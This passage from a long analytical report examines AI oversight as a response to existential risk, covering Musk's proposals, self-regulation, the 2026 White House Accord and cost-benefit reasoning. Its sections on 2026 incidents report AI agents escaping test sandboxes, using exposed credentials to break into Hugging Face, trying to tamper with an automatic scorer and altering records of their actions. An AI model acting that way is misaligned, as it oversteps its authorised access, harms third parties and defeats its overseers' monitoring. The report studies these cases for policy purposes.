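# National and International Oversight of AI as a Response to Existential Risk

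## Elon Musk's call for oversight and the terms of the debate

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, took audience questions at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He guessed that artificial intelligence (AI) was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports these remarks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined some months before, published almost the same text.

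Oversight means supervision by a public authority that can demand information, check it and act on it. Musk called for such oversight of AI in an answer at a conference in 2014, and the idea of using it to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad has since spread to legislatures, company policies and talks between governments. He said the purpose was to keep people from doing "something very foolish", but he did not name an agency or say whether it would supervise research, finished products or whole companies. He also did not say whether it would have enforcement powers, such as fining a company or stopping a project.

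### Musk's position since 2014

Musk wrote in 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama to encourage AI regulation. PJ Media's *Elon Musk Pleads for AI Regulation in Tucker Carlson Interview* (2023), quoting Fortune, reports that the two men had dinner in February 2015. In July 2017 Musk urged US state governors at their summer meeting to regulate AI before it caused harm. He argued that governments usually write safety rules after a disaster and a public outcry, which would be too late with AI. He acknowledged that businesses find rules annoying. According to The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017), he was then co-chairman of OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory founded in late 2015, so he was asking for rules on work he was part of.

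In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatories. Carrier Management (2023) reported that the Musk Foundation was the biggest contributor to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the letter. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories did not define how to measure a model's power.

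Musk gave his most specific proposal in April 2023, in a television interview with Tucker Carlson. He described an agency that would first gain insight into AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules, much as the Federal Aviation Administration works with aircraft makers. Aviation officials can also ground an aircraft, but Musk did not say whether his agency could take an AI model out of use.

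Less than four months after the pause letter, Musk presented xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. Its goal was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reported his reasoning that a smarter system would be less likely to wipe out humanity. He gave a more resigned explanation in a July 2026 interview with The Economist, partially transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said that he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI, and that the result was faster progress, which he had not intended. He said one could either be sad about that or join the club.

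The best evidence that Musk meant his calls for regulation is his support in August 2024 for SB 1047, a California bill that would probably have covered his own company, xAI. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Musk posted on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

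xAI's own record on safety and oversight is patchier. In July 2025 it launched its model Grok 4 without a published safety report, then published one the following month. Also in July 2025, it agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, objecting that other parts were harmful to innovation. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), as of July 2026 xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies share information about threats.

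Musk's financial interest in oversight is less clear than his critics suggest. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, is among those who are suspicious of all the executives now calling for caution. xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026, and Musk has since said that he will rename it SpaceXSI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*. SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, values Anthropic's arrangements alone at about $3.1 billion a month and adds that Musk had told his engineers they were trailing their competitors. A slowdown by the leading developers would help xAI compete, but SpaceX would lose rental income if Anthropic and Google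 trained less.

By July 2026 Musk's preferred remedy had changed. In the Economist interview he proposed that rival companies get a week or two of early access to each other's new models, and that government act only when a company fails to fix a flagged problem. He argued that officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge what is safe to release. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks* reports that he wanted the scheme to include Chinese companies, with warnings going to both Washington and Beijing. He also sounded fatalistic, saying that he could not stop AI if he wanted to, and that perhaps nobody should press a stop button if there were one, since abundance for all was the most likely outcome. When the interviewer asked whether he still saw a 10 to 20% chance that robots would end humanity, he replied that in the long run we are all dead, and did not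 give a number.

Musk's statements on AI oversight in September 2026 were mixed. *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post from 1 September, summarises a video in which Musk tells a G20 meeting that new technologies should be legal by default and that heavy regulation favours established firms. When Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, Musk answered "Dario is right", according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) adds that he later limited his agreement to the warning about danger and did not adopt Amodei's whole plan for slowing and regulating AI. That would fit his recommendation two days after his reply to Amodei, when he again called for mutual testing, now with "three or four" leading Chinese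 companies. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* noted that his rivals had not agreed to it, though he thought China probably would. On 5 November, Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Musk replied only that "It's a Brave New World", according to Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026).

Musk's warning has stayed much the same, but his proposed remedy has shifted from a public agency towards checks among competitors. Such checks might find real faults, but they are not oversight in the sense above, because a competitor cannot force anyone to hand over a document or withdraw a model, and it profits from a rival's delay.

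### Existential risk and two ways it could come about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes outcomes that people survive but never recover from, such as a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. It excludes terrible events that humanity could recover from, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population but left survivors able to rebuild. Musk's argument to the governors rests on the permanence of an existential catastrophe, because legislators normally learn from accidents, and nobody could apply the lesson after one of this kind. This makes regulation difficult, since legislators must write rules against a harm that nobody has observed.

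Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. For example, a developer might train a system to pursue goals through long tasks, and the training might instil a goal slightly different from the intended one. The operators might then give the system access to computers and money to make it more useful. If their corrections later interfered with its goal, the system might evade them by concealing its actions or copying itself to other machines. If it were capable enough, nobody could shut it down. Musk's own example, in TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, is an AI that takes over military systems and orders the launch of a nuclear weapon. The idea that a system could become impossible to stop is conjecture, but part of this scenario has already occurred on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that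 two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test.

People could use AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI never escapes human control. For example, a group that wants to kill many people but lacks the skill could subscribe to, download or steal a capable model and get around its refusals. The model could then supply the missing expertise, such as how to make a pathogen or disable a power grid, and the group could succeed in an attack that would otherwise have failed. The catastrophe would be existential only if the damage also spread worldwide and was irreversible, which is much harder to bring about than mass murder.

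Misuse and loss of control call for checks at different times. Much of the defence against misuse is deciding who may use a model and preventing its theft. Loss of control can begin inside the developer before release, as when OpenAI's models got loose during an internal test. A review by rivals in the last week or two before release does not address that earlier stage.

How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Musk has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, regards safety as an engineering problem. He told the summit at which Musk also spoke that companies should concentrate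 on building the technology safely rather than simply slow the industry down. President Donald Trump has called the fears a hoax.

### Models, training compute and developers

The term "AI" is too vague to put in a law. The Register complained in 2017 that it was hard to understand what the term referred to, and it still is. Most proposals for oversight therefore concern models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers while processing text, images and other data. A general-purpose model can write software and answer medical questions without separate training for each, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Which models count as frontier models therefore changes over time. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but stopped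 being one long ago.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter and token to produce an output and four more to work out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data needs about

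6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This figure interests lawmakers because it offers one answer to the question that the pause letter left open. Capability has tended to rise with a model's size and the number of specialised chips used to train it, as Fortune observed at the time. A company can also calculate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But two models with the same training compute can differ in what they can do.

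The developer is the company or body that trains the model. A bank that uses Anthropic's Claude to answer its customers is a user, not a developer. SpaceX develops Grok and rents machines to Anthropic, but it is not Claude's developer. A duty to test for dangerous abilities makes most sense for the developer, who knows how the training went and can change it.

### Self-regulation, national law, international coordination and bans

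Calls to "regulate AI" can mean different things. Under self-regulation, developers set their own rules, alone or jointly, and no public authority can punish a breach. The Frontier Model Forum works this way, and Musk's proposed mutual testing mostly would too. The usual objection is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. According to Fortune (2026), this is why staff at the laboratories have asked for government-backed rules that hold every company to the same standard at the same time.

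National regulation is binding law that a state enforces against developers within its jurisdiction. An agency modelled on aviation regulators would fall into this category. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an intermediate option in July 2026, a standards body that the industry would pay for and the US government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary but could later become binding rules. Musk endorsed the idea, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

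Governments coordinate internationally by making commitments to one another. These can range from a promise to report incidents to a treaty with inspections, modeled on nuclear arms control.

A ban forbids an activity outright instead of attaching conditions to it, and a state can impose one alone or with others. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 23 September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules (Roy, 2026, *It's a Brave New World*), so the bill combines a ban, a pause and ordinary regulation. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, objected to a training ban at a conference in November 2026, after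 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had called for a pause. Hodak spoke of "an exhaustive surveillance state". The force of his objection depends on where training can take place. Inspectors can watch a handful of enormous data centres, but if training comes to need only modest equipment, they would have to look almost everywhere.

Musk's sentence needed both "national" and "international" because a government can regulate AI companies in its own country, but its citizens also face danger from models developed elsewhere. If a company in country A trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and people all over the world use it, the government of A can send inspectors to the company, read its test results and order it to withhold the model. The government of B has none of these powers over the company. It can block the service at home, but a pathogen released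 in a third country could still cross its borders. If the company publishes the model's weights, as the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 did in 2026, blocking a website achieves little because anyone can download and run a copy.

National oversight determines who can enforce rules on a developer within a country. It gives that country's government no reason to be strict for another country's sake, and it does not reach a foreign competitor that trains a similar model under no rules. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An international agreement covers what governments owe each other, but it still needs national law because someone with legal authority in the developer's country has to order the data centre to open for inspection.

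Anyone designing oversight therefore has to make several decisions, in roughly this order. The first is whether society needs public rules at all or can leave developers to police themselves. If rules are needed, the designer must choose which models and companies to cover, and find out how much existing law already requires of them. The next decision is what powers to give the regulator, which might range from requesting documents to blocking a model's release and shutting it down. A regulator can use these powers sensibly only if it knows what a model does, so the designer must also decide who tests the models and who audits the companies. International oversight requires choosing an institution, and states need a reason to join it, a reason to stay, and a way to check on governments they do not trust. The pace of the technology affects all of these choices, because a rule that takes three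 years to agree may apply to models that nobody trains any more.

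## Whether developers can be left to regulate themselves

The argument for public oversight of frontier models rests on four premises:

1. AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Developers would bear only a small part of the harm, and they compete too hard to hold back on their own.
3. Rules can lower the risk.
4. The rules cost less than the harm they prevent.

Some opponents of regulation think the existential danger from AI is imaginary, while others take it seriously but expect the state to make it worse.

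### Estimates of the risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so people inside the field share the worry. But the statement contains no probability estimate or policy proposal, and someone who put the risk at 1% and opposed every AI bill in Congress could have signed it sincerely.

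In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group of respondents was asked about the same outcome arising from humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one route to that outcome, so the second median should have been lower, and the respondents were probably not reporting settled beliefs.

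In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, and had them debate in teams and revise their forecasts over several months. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. They thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That counts against their forecasts of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about extinction.

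Developers have mostly given their own estimates of the risk in interviews. Besides the figures from Musk and Hubinger, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. None of them has published a calculation. Developers also have conflicting interests, since raising alarm makes their products look powerful but also invites regulation.

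### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of AI systems acting against their developer's intentions. The systems were agents, models that run commands and use software tools over many steps. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, according to its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent passed a task by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers with fewer safeguards than its public products have, but these computers shared an internal server for installing software. The agents found ways to use that server to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

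The test encouraged persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were stuck began searching outside services for answers. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and used them to get into the company's servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found in the records. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The motive that appeared most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Most agents already had the hidden text, but their reasoning included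 a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. In early July the security team rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board, and testing resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

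Other developers then reported their own cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. It added a fourth case in September. Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’* lists Google and Meta among the companies that have disclosed incidents, and cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI are investigating tens of thousands. Without a definition of an incident, it is hard to judge severity from that total. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article critical of the large developers, reports that OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system.

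These events meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against human intentions, and for weeks nobody with the authority to stop them understood what they were doing. But people could still stop them, and once OpenAI understood what had happened, it ended the runs and quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to alter records of their actions, and OpenAI quotes some that declined to take part. Neither account shows any sign that the agents were pursuing a goal that would have outlasted the test.

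Commentators have drawn very different lessons from this. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents the incidents as confirmation of arguments that were once theoretical, but concedes that the incidents caused no significant damage. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, warns against treating the agents' reasoning as a record of plotting, because it is text that a language model produced in response to a program's prompts. He is right about how to read the transcripts, but Hugging Face still had intruders on its servers, whatever was going on inside the models.

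Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for the attack. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she argues that basic engineering practice would have prevented it, and that talk of machine autonomy lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. OpenAI's own findings partly support her. Before the attack, it had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the improved system it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When it later reran such tests with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If Khlaaf is right, a regulator would still have reason to act, because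 the incident is good evidence that a leading developer neglects precautions it already has, even if it is weak evidence for runaway machines.

### Sceptics of catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton set out the best-known alternative to the catastrophic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They argue that a capability developed in the laboratory gives power over the world only when organisations adopt it, and that hospitals, banks and armies adopt slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences, which gives people time to notice and fix faults. They regard AI as a tool that humans can keep under control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs, and they would rather make society resilient to misuse than restrict who may build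 models.

The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured fits their view, because ordinary controls worked well once somebody applied them. Where the accident happened fits it less well. The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no cautious customer to limit its contact with the outside world. Slow adoption protects people much less from the systems AI companies run internally than from the products they release.

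Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that today's systems will lead to anything that could threaten humanity. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan properly. He has compared writing rules for superhuman AI to regulating jet travel in 1925, before anybody had built the engine. He also holds that a wish to dominate comes from evolution rather than from intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build limits into future systems. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that he still did not see language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence.

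He may be right about that, but a system can do harm well short of human-level intelligence. The July agents kept up a multi-stage attack for days, which weakens the claim that such systems cannot plan well enough to be dangerous. A difficult test and too little supervision were enough to produce the attack, without any wish to dominate. LeCun's doubts carry more weight against the further claim that such behaviour will become unstoppable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates incidents from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control, and nothing disclosed in 2026 comes near Level 5. The premise that the risk is serious therefore rests partly on observed accidents and partly on an extrapolation that reasonable people reject.

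### Competition and voluntary commitments

If a developer worth $1 trillion causes an accident that costs the world $100 trillion, the courts can take everything the company owns and 99% of the loss will still fall on other people. A company that compares only its own gains and losses will therefore spend too little on prevention. Extinction would also kill the executives and their families, which gives them a motive for caution that a polluting factory's owner lacks. But an executive who believes that a rival will build the same system anyway has little reason to stop, because she would expect to lose the revenue without much reducing the danger.

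Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, thinks developers still have strong reasons to behave well. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he points out that they need customers to trust their products while polls show deep scepticism, and that many of their employees are worried themselves, having seen models the public has not. Both motives are real, but customers can only punish the faults they hear about, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

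Companies' earlier promises are a better guide than their motives to whether they can regulate themselves. In July 2023 leading developers gave President Joe Biden a set of voluntary commitments, including internal and external attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour in new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied the commitments about particular models only to models more powerful overall than the best of that time, such as GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, now says that the administration knew pledges alone would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. President Trump revoked that order after taking office.

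Anthropic's record shows how competition weakens a safety commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The condition reflects the usual worry about less careful rivals. But frontier developers are often close together, so the company has kept the promise only for the situation in which it is easiest to keep. It is hard to find better evidence that competition undermines voluntary commitments, especially since Anthropic has emphasised its caution more than any other developer.

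OpenAI's conduct, however, shows that a leading developer can hold back in the middle of a race. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, one type of training, for the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run of that kind. It described the cost and the delay to its research as significant. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, on 3 September. Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training had bypassed internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had also shelved the release planned for October. But OpenAI held back only after its safeguards had failed, and it alone decided what to pause and when to start again.

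OpenAI also set the terms on which outsiders could examine the July attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May and kept attacking OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and planned repairs from the review. The investigators took no payment and praised OpenAI for handing over about 1,300 transcripts, but they had no power to demand more.

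Companies might solve the competition problem by slowing down together, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" their work. A government rule that binds every developer avoids this problem.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

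On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is the fullest test so far of whether developers can regulate themselves with the government's approval. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. The signatories first declare that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then describe four layers of controls.

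Under the first layer, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure any problems get fixed. AI Central objects that every frontier laboratory already has such arrangements. OpenAI had monitors and a security team in July, but the monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong.

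In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. The Accord's published wording does not provide for evaluators embedded inside the companies, although some accounts describe them that way. The company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a testing method. In the fourth layer, each company designates an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and the auditors and ensure that the company deals with their findings.

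Nobody else has a right to those reports. An auditor who found that a model had broken into a hospital's network would inform the developer's directors, and the Accord would not oblige them to tell the government, the hospital or the public. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Under the remaining clauses, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They also acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Bills already before Congress would do this for some of the steps.

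National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* finds that the Accord has no penalties for companies that break their word and no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States criticizes the Accord. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The official objects particularly to the phrase "we believe each company should implement", where government lawyers would have written "shall", because nobody can prove that a company has failed to believe something.

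The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce public promises indirectly, because it can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. Mehta considers this the main means of enforcement, and Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes it as a way to make a flexible pledge partly enforceable. It works best when the promise is precise. Lawyers could argue for years over whether controls are "robust", although the signatories end with a firmer statement that their companies are "committed to doing this". A company can also avoid this enforcement by promising less or by never signing. The FTC had already opened an investigation of several developers before the Accord existed.

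The promises became more precise on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines the White House announced. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the company still decides whether the auditor may examine anything that matters.

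Sanger (2026) remarks in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that it is hard to find another industry with so much potential for harm that the government trusts to regulate itself. Drug companies cannot approve their own drugs, and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft, although the Federal Aviation Administration delegates some of the certification work to Boeing employees.

### Capture, state power and lost benefits

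The Federal Aviation Administration has long delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the agency had not properly understood the flight-control software involved. Economists call this problem regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that is supposed to regulate it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal case, because companies care far more about the rules for their industry than the average member of the public does.

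AI developers are well placed to capture their regulators, since they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Critics also suspect them of wanting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". AI Central makes the same criticism of the Accord, arguing that if Congress one day turns the four layers into law, the signatories will have written the rules and complied in advance, while newcomers and developers of freely downloadable models will have to build the whole apparatus from scratch.

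Lawmakers can answer part of this by exempting small developers. Capture can also happen without a statute. Under the Accord, the regulated companies write the standards, choose the auditors and receive the reports, so they control their own oversight. The Cato Institute, which favours the Accord, concedes that smaller companies had no seat at the table. A public agency at least has to publish its rules and defend them in court. Despite its failures, the aviation agency also had the power to ground the 737 MAX, and it did so in March 2019, after most other countries had. The aviation example suggests that an imperfect regulator can still reduce risk, although aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from and a regulator of existential risk would not.

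Oversight may also concentrate power. An authority that decides which models may exist could favour friendly companies or punish critics, and a government with privileged access to the best models could use them against its own citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to keeping advanced AI in few hands because they think it makes society more fragile. The Cato Institute cites the US government's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon, as signs of how officials might abuse a vague mandate.

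Those measures did not require a law on AI safety, however. The US government already has considerable power over developers through export controls, contracts and informal pressure, and the question is whether it uses that power under published rules. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, but the framework for it stayed confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him in September to make it public. A statute that granted narrow powers, required the government to state its reasons and provided a right of appeal would restrain the government more than a confidential framework does. The worry applies most strongly to a worldwide training ban, which was the target of Hodak's remark about a surveillance state.

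Rules also delay benefits. If holding back a model for a year delays a cancer drug by a year, patients will die whom the drug would have saved. Regulators tend to neglect these patients because nobody can identify them, a complaint economists have made about slow drug approval since the 1970s. Defenders of oversight reply that delayed benefits can still arrive, whereas extinction would end medical progress too, and that hospitals can keep using existing models in the meantime. These replies work when a few models are delayed by weeks, but they are weaker for a pause of many years, because a great many people would die in that time of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.

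### Weighing a rule against an uncertain risk

A simple calculation shows what the dispute over costs depends on. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the rule, *r* the fraction by which the rule reduces it, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the rule, including delayed benefits. The rule is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so 20 years of it, $2,000 trillion, can serve as a crude stand-in for *L*. The rule is assumed to cost $1 trillion in total. The two values for *p* are the median researcher's estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey and the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, treated as if both referred to the period that the rule covers.

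| Probability without the rule | Reduction by the rule | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $10 trillion | +$9 trillion |
| 5% | 1% | $1 trillion | 0 |
| 0.38% | 10% | $0.76 trillion | −$0.24 trillion |
| 0.38% | 1% | $0.08 trillion | −$0.92 trillion |

If the same rule removes a tenth of the risk, its benefit is well above its cost by the researcher's estimate and slightly below it by the superforecaster's. If it removes only a hundredth, even the researcher should be indifferent. A rule that drove development towards less careful companies could make *r* negative, and would then do harm at any probability. The result depends just as much on the cost. If the rule delayed by a year an AI boom worth 10% of world output, *C* would be about $10 trillion, and the researcher's gain in the first row would vanish.

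Better surveys of *p* would not settle the matter, because the verdict depends equally on *r*, and hardly anyone has asked experts to estimate *r* for a particular law. Estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 13 between two groups of informed people, and the researchers' answers shifted with the wording of the question. It is also unclear what respondents assumed. Someone who answers 5% may already expect governments to step in, in which case their estimate of the risk without rules would be higher.

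The value of *L* is no more certain. Some philosophers would count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes *L* so large that almost any rule passes, however small its effect, and the test cannot help a legislator choose between two bills. The calculation can also undervalue a rule, because it ignores every harm short of catastrophe. A rule that prevented a few attacks like the one on Hugging Face would have some value even if the existential risk were zero.

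The calculation is more useful for comparing rules than for deciding whether to regulate at all. A duty to report serious incidents and let outsiders inspect the records imposes little burden, so it can be justified at probabilities of catastrophe that a sceptic would accept. It would also produce some of the evidence that the estimates now lack. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to reduce uncertainty by monitoring AI failures. Requiring permission before training or release imposes a far greater burden, so supporters have to defend a higher probability of catastrophe, a larger reduction in that probability, or both.

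## Which models and companies to cover

A law on frontier models needs a trigger, a condition that determines which developers it binds. A duty to report serious incidents is a small burden for OpenAI, but it could take up much of the time of a university group that trains a small model on borrowed computers, with almost no benefit to the public. Legislators have mostly considered four triggers: the compute used to train a model, what the model can do, how large its developer is, and what the developer is doing with it.

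Compute is the most common trigger for coverage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) explains that compute is appealing because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power and are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to the chips, and compute can be expressed as a number.

### Counting operations

The estimate of six operations per parameter and token needs one refinement for current models. Many of them are "mixtures of experts", networks in which only some of the parameters work on any one token, and only these active parameters count. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens needs

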